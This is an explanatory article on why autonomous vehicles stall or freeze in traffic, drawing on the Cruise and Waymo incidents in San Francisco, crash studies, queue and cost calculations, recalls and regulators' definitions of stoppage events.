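J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At the two highest levels of automation, the car must reach this state without relying on a human to take over.

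Under the standard, where the car should stop depends on what has failed and where the car is. It may stop in its lane, leave the flow of traffic or return to its depot. A car with a steering fault, for example, may have to stop in its lane. The risk is "minimal" only compared with the car's other options, so a stop in the middle of a junction can meet the definition and still put others in considerable danger.

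Moving a stopped vehicle to a better place can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. It should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

When a learned policy freezes, the network is giving waiting a higher value than going at each step. The car has stopped, but it hasn't reached a minimal risk condition. Nothing in the system has determined that the trip should end, so nothing triggers hazard lights or a call for help. A designer would need a separate monitor to detect that the car has been stopped too long.

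A car that pauses to ask a remote worker for advice is a different case because it is meant to continue, but the stop lasts until an answer arrives.

### Rear-end collisions and risky overtaking

A rear-end collision is more severe when the front car is stopped than when it is moving with traffic, because the difference in speed is larger. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stopped car of the same mass and the two move on together. Each car's speed changes by 25 km/h. If the front car had been travelling at 40 km/h, each car's speed would have changed by only 5 km/h, and the crash would have absorbed one twenty-fifth of the energy.

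A following driver with enough warning can avoid hitting the stalled vehicle. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before braking and about 14 more while braking hard, for a total of about 35 metres. Drivers can easily see that far on a straight street in daylight, but less easily around a bend or at night, and they need to see much farther on a fast road.

At a roundabout entry, the driver behind a waiting car is also watching the circulating traffic. If a gap opens that almost anyone would take, that driver may start rolling forward while still looking to the side, and hit the car ahead if it hasn't moved. These collisions usually happen at low speed, but a frozen car creates the risk each time it fails to take an obvious gap.

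Other drivers may also try to get around the stopped car. A driver who accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared needs about 4.5 seconds to cover 20 metres, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 62 metres in that time. The stopped car may also hide the oncoming car, or a pedestrian crossing in front of it. These dangers follow from the speeds, distances and sight lines involved, but there don't seem to be any published counts of crashes caused by drivers passing stalled robotaxis.

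### What crash studies leave out

Crash reports give some indirect evidence that automated cars stop when other drivers don't expect it. *Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* (Petrović, Mijailović and Pešić, 2020) compared crashes in California and found that rear-end collisions made up a larger share of crashes for automated cars than for conventional ones.

A high share of rear-end collisions can also mean that automated cars have fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them rear-end collisions. If an automated fleet has the same 30 rear-end collisions over that distance but only 20 other crashes, its rear-end share is 60%, double the human share, even though other drivers hit the automated cars no more often.

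*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) covers 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most comparable situations, the odds of a crash were lower for vehicles with automated driving systems, but they were about twice as high when turning and about five times as high at dawn or dusk. The turning result is relevant to junctions, but the comparison doesn't separate cars that stopped for no reason from cars that turned into somebody's path.

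Neither study isolates the risk of stopping unexpectedly. That would require knowing whether the front car in each crash had a reason to stop, and how often cars made similar stops without being hit.

A fleet could have an excellent crash record and still cause serious harm by stalling. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a claim by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure leaves out an ambulance stuck behind a Waymo, and probably also a crash between two drivers trying to get around one.

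### How other drivers read a halt

*The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) studies hesitation in Waymo cars and in Teslas running "Full Self-Driving" software, using videos uploaded by members of the public. It focuses on moments when road users had to settle who would go and who would yield. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them.

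Their analysis treats movement as communication. A human driver who slows down and leaves space is offering to let someone else go first. If the automated car then stays put, the driver has to work out whether it has declined the offer, missed it or broken down. Both vehicles may then start at the same time. Stopping can therefore make it less clear who will go next, even when the car stopped to avoid uncertainty.

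We can't judge from the videos how common this is, because people are more likely to upload a strange drive than a dull one. The videos also don't show what happened inside the software. A car that fails to accept an offered gap behaves very much like a frozen one, but the cause could be a prediction, a hand-written rule or a learned policy.

### The cost of time

At a busy junction, the delay from a stopped car grows faster than the length of the stop. Suppose cars arrive at a rate of λ per minute, a stalled car blocks the only lane for T minutes, and the queue then leaves at μ cars per minute. If nobody turns around, the total delay is

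delay = ½λT² × μ / (μ − λ)

If 10 cars arrive per minute and 30 per minute can leave once the road clears, a 2-minute stop produces a queue of 20 cars, about 140 metres long, and a combined delay of 30 minutes. A 40-minute stop lasts 20 times as long but causes 400 times the delay, or 200 hours. In practice, many drivers would take another route, and the queue might block the previous junction.

A count of stops therefore says little about the harm unless it comes with their durations and locations.

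### Cruise and the federal inquiry of 2022

Cruise and Waymo began driverless operations in San Francisco in 2022, and stalled cars soon became a public issue. That July, WIRED reported that groups of Cruise cars had stopped in the street after losing contact with the company's servers. One group blocked a junction for hours in late June.

In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. The agency reasoned that both problems turn a car into an unexpected obstacle. It said immobilised cars could cause collisions, endanger passengers getting out, and obstruct other traffic, including emergency vehicles.

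The three rear-end collisions that helped prompt the inquiry followed hard braking, so they don't show that drivers run into cars that have been stopped for minutes. In August 2024, Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 cars over the braking.

In the months before August 2023, San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases in which automated cars stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, and other city bodies argued that the state's reporting rules left large gaps in the information about such hazards. The California Public Utilities Commission still let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, but acknowledged continuing safety challenges in the same resolution.

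When operators have explained the Cruise stalls, they have mostly cited lost or slow communication. A car that stops because it can't reach a server is different from one that has learned to stop because its rewards favor stopping.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Early reports, such as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), suggested that the robotaxis had trouble because they lost contact with their remote staff. The company operating them later gave regulators a more specific explanation.

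A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. In its filing with the state commission, Waymo (2026) says this worked without notable problems for the first hours. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions until somebody answered. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

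This kind of system can fail quite suddenly. Suppose the remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. At nine requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait 12 minutes. (These figures are invented to show the effect and don't describe Waymo's own operation.)

Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS). A system that helps each car separately isn't well suited to this.

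Several different counts exist for that day. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) draws on the city's emergency calls and staff reports. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives the number of cars that people had to retrieve.

| Count | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the blackout area for some part of the period | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition | 1,593 | Waymo |
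| Manual retrievals | at least 63 | SFCTA |
| Separate incidents reported to the city | 42 | SFMTA |
| Reported incidents that involved blocked public transport | 7 | SFMTA |
| Reported incidents in which first responders moved a car | at least 4 | SFMTA |

The 829 cars averaged about two qualifying stops each, so SFCTA also mistakes stops for cars when it writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. If all the cars had been in the area for the full 11 hours, the rate would be one stop per car every 5.7 hours. Many were there for less time, so the true rate per hour of operation was higher.

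Waymo notes that the total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic, so not all of these stops were at dark signals. Waymo reported earlier, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings.

The 42 incidents are a large rise from six on the previous Saturday, but they account for less than 3% of the stops. Many of the other stops may have bothered nobody. The city believes its figure is far too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and didn't record everything.

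The company built the confirmation request into the system, and the shortage of remote help determined how long the cars waited. Waiting for confirmation resembles stopping under a safety constraint when uncertainty is too high, but nothing published about that evening shows that a reinforcement-learning policy had learned to stand still.

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests.

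### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

The city's records contain three cases in which a Waymo interfered with the fire department that day.

Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other units. The stall happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain it. The cause isn't public.

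A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that San Francisco dispatchers had sent at 5:14 p.m. to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city hasn't reported what happened to the patient.

The third case was a working fire in Chinatown. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue in front of another unit. The city had already sent the robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called to have the car removed was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the first message.

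These delays also took up emergency operators' time on a day when they received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., operators spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

Immobilised Waymos also disrupted public transport. They were involved in all seven transit incidents, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. In the queue calculation, a bus counts as one vehicle, although it may carry dozens of people.

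Waymo and the city disagree about part of this record. At a January hearing, the company acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a later filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which first responders took over a car and moved it, while the city counts at least four. The periods covered by the two counts differ by only an hour or two at either end.

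Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should ask for proof that Waymo's fleet can handle an earthquake, which could cut power and phone connections and start fires all at once. Cars running the same software can all stop for the same reason, whereas human drivers would make different mistakes.

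### Passengers and unfinished trips

A stall can also endanger passengers, since another vehicle might hit the car while they're inside and getting out may mean stepping into traffic. Waymo instructs riders to stay seated with their belts fastened if the car can't proceed, but they may get out if they choose. When the state commission asked whether the cars that stopped during the power cut had passengers, Waymo described its instructions and support line but didn't give a number.

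More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Those cars would count as successes in a simulated test with a long enough time limit, though a passenger in a hurry might consider the delay a failure.

A reliable service also has to keep running. Waymo had to suspend rides for the evening, which solved only part of the problem. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m., because the cars already on the road still had to get off it.

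### Flat batteries and the federal warning of July 2026

After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymos sat in heavy traffic for so long that some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Company staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and remove them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with an empty battery cannot move, whatever action its policy selects. A planner that predicted the traffic might have sent the cars home earlier, but this was a failure of fleet management rather than of judging gaps in traffic.

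Four days later, the federal regulator wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions and called developers to meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions.

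The letter does not give the number of incidents or their causes, and it does not separate cars that stopped from cars that kept going. In one case in June, a police officer had to move a Waymo out of the way of crews heading for a gas explosion at an apartment building, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that first-responder leaders told regulators the fleets' performance was "backsliding" and complained of, among other things, cars freezing on active roads. They use "freezing" for any car that has stopped and won't go, a broader meaning than in research. Growing fleets would produce more incidents even if each car performed as well as before.

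### How regulators define and count a stop

In November 2024, California's utilities commission announced that operators would have to report "stoppage events" (CPUC, 2024). Under its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, a stoppage event occurs when a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help.

The minimum duration excludes a car that blocks a junction for 110 seconds, even if an ambulance is behind it. It may also be unclear whether a car needed the advice a remote worker gave it. Waymo argues that only an expert review of each event could settle this, and that some of the cars counted were waiting in ordinary traffic.

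The time threshold also rules out any comparison with the simulated experiments. Cao and Yun's episodes last 13 seconds, about a ninth of the state's minimum for a stoppage event, so a car that froze for an entire episode would not meet the definition.

Where a vehicle stops matters as much as how long it stops. A bill in California's 2023–24 legislative session defined a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active traffic lane during which the car can't continue driving, excluding stops to pick up or drop off passengers or goods. The time threshold would have been 180 seconds unless the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) chose a shorter one. The definition would leave out a car waiting harmlessly at the kerb, which the commission's count may include.

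In April 2026, the California DMV adopted its own new rules for autonomous vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Manufacturers now have to report immobilisations, in some cases monthly (California DMV, *Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Emergency officials can also order companies to direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). Such orders should help with cars that can still drive, but not with stalled ones.

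No one has yet published a rate of stalls per kilometre for these fleets. Calculating one would require the number of stops and the distance driven for the same period and place. Waymo disclosed its December figure voluntarily but still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. SFMTA wants the duration and location of each event made public so that the city can plan for emergencies.

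Even a complete public count of stalled vehicles wouldn't measure freezing, because it would also include stops caused by flat batteries, lost connections and blocked roads. Regulators would need to know the cause of each stop and, when there was no obvious fault, whether the car had a safe way forward.

### Recalls for moving too soon

Several recent recalls concern the opposite mistake. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over the way its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating them on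 6 November.

This wasn't a stall, and a car with a stronger tendency to wait might have avoided the collision. The same is true of the behavior that led to a recall in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymos on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

A December 2025 recall of Waymo's cars shows how an effort to keep traffic moving can go wrong. Cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights set off again before the lights went out. In describing the defect, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions that Waymo had designed the cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. Apparently, this design contributed to cars driving on when children might be crossing. The recall's software update may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened a further inquiry in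 November 2026, and most of the violations behind it came after the update.

Responding to the December stalls by just making cars more willing to move could cause more failures like these. The cars have to recognise which stops are necessary, and training them to do that is harder than changing how readily they move.

### Is a brief stop better than a likely crash?

A stop is usually better than a crash. The two are easier to compare if every outcome is given a value in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. Suppose an hour of a driver's time is worth $20 and an average crash costs $20,000. In the queue example, a 2-minute stop causes half an hour of total delay, which costs $10. The stop is worth that cost if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a crash.

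A 40-minute stop in the same traffic costs $4,000, so it is justified only if the crash it would prevent had at least a 1 in 5 chance of happening. Real drivers would turn around, which would reduce that cost, but the calculation also leaves out ambulances, fires and collisions with the stopped car. The figures are illustrative, though any plausible prices would make a short stop much easier to justify than a long one.

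The comparison also assumes that the car must either take a dangerous gap or stay where it is. The car can often wait a few seconds for a better gap, edge forward, pull to the side or get advice from a person. The risk of a crash may be high now but very low ten seconds later, when the car no longer has its original reason for stopping.

At an empty roundabout, waiting avoids almost no risk, so even a $10 delay is too much to pay.
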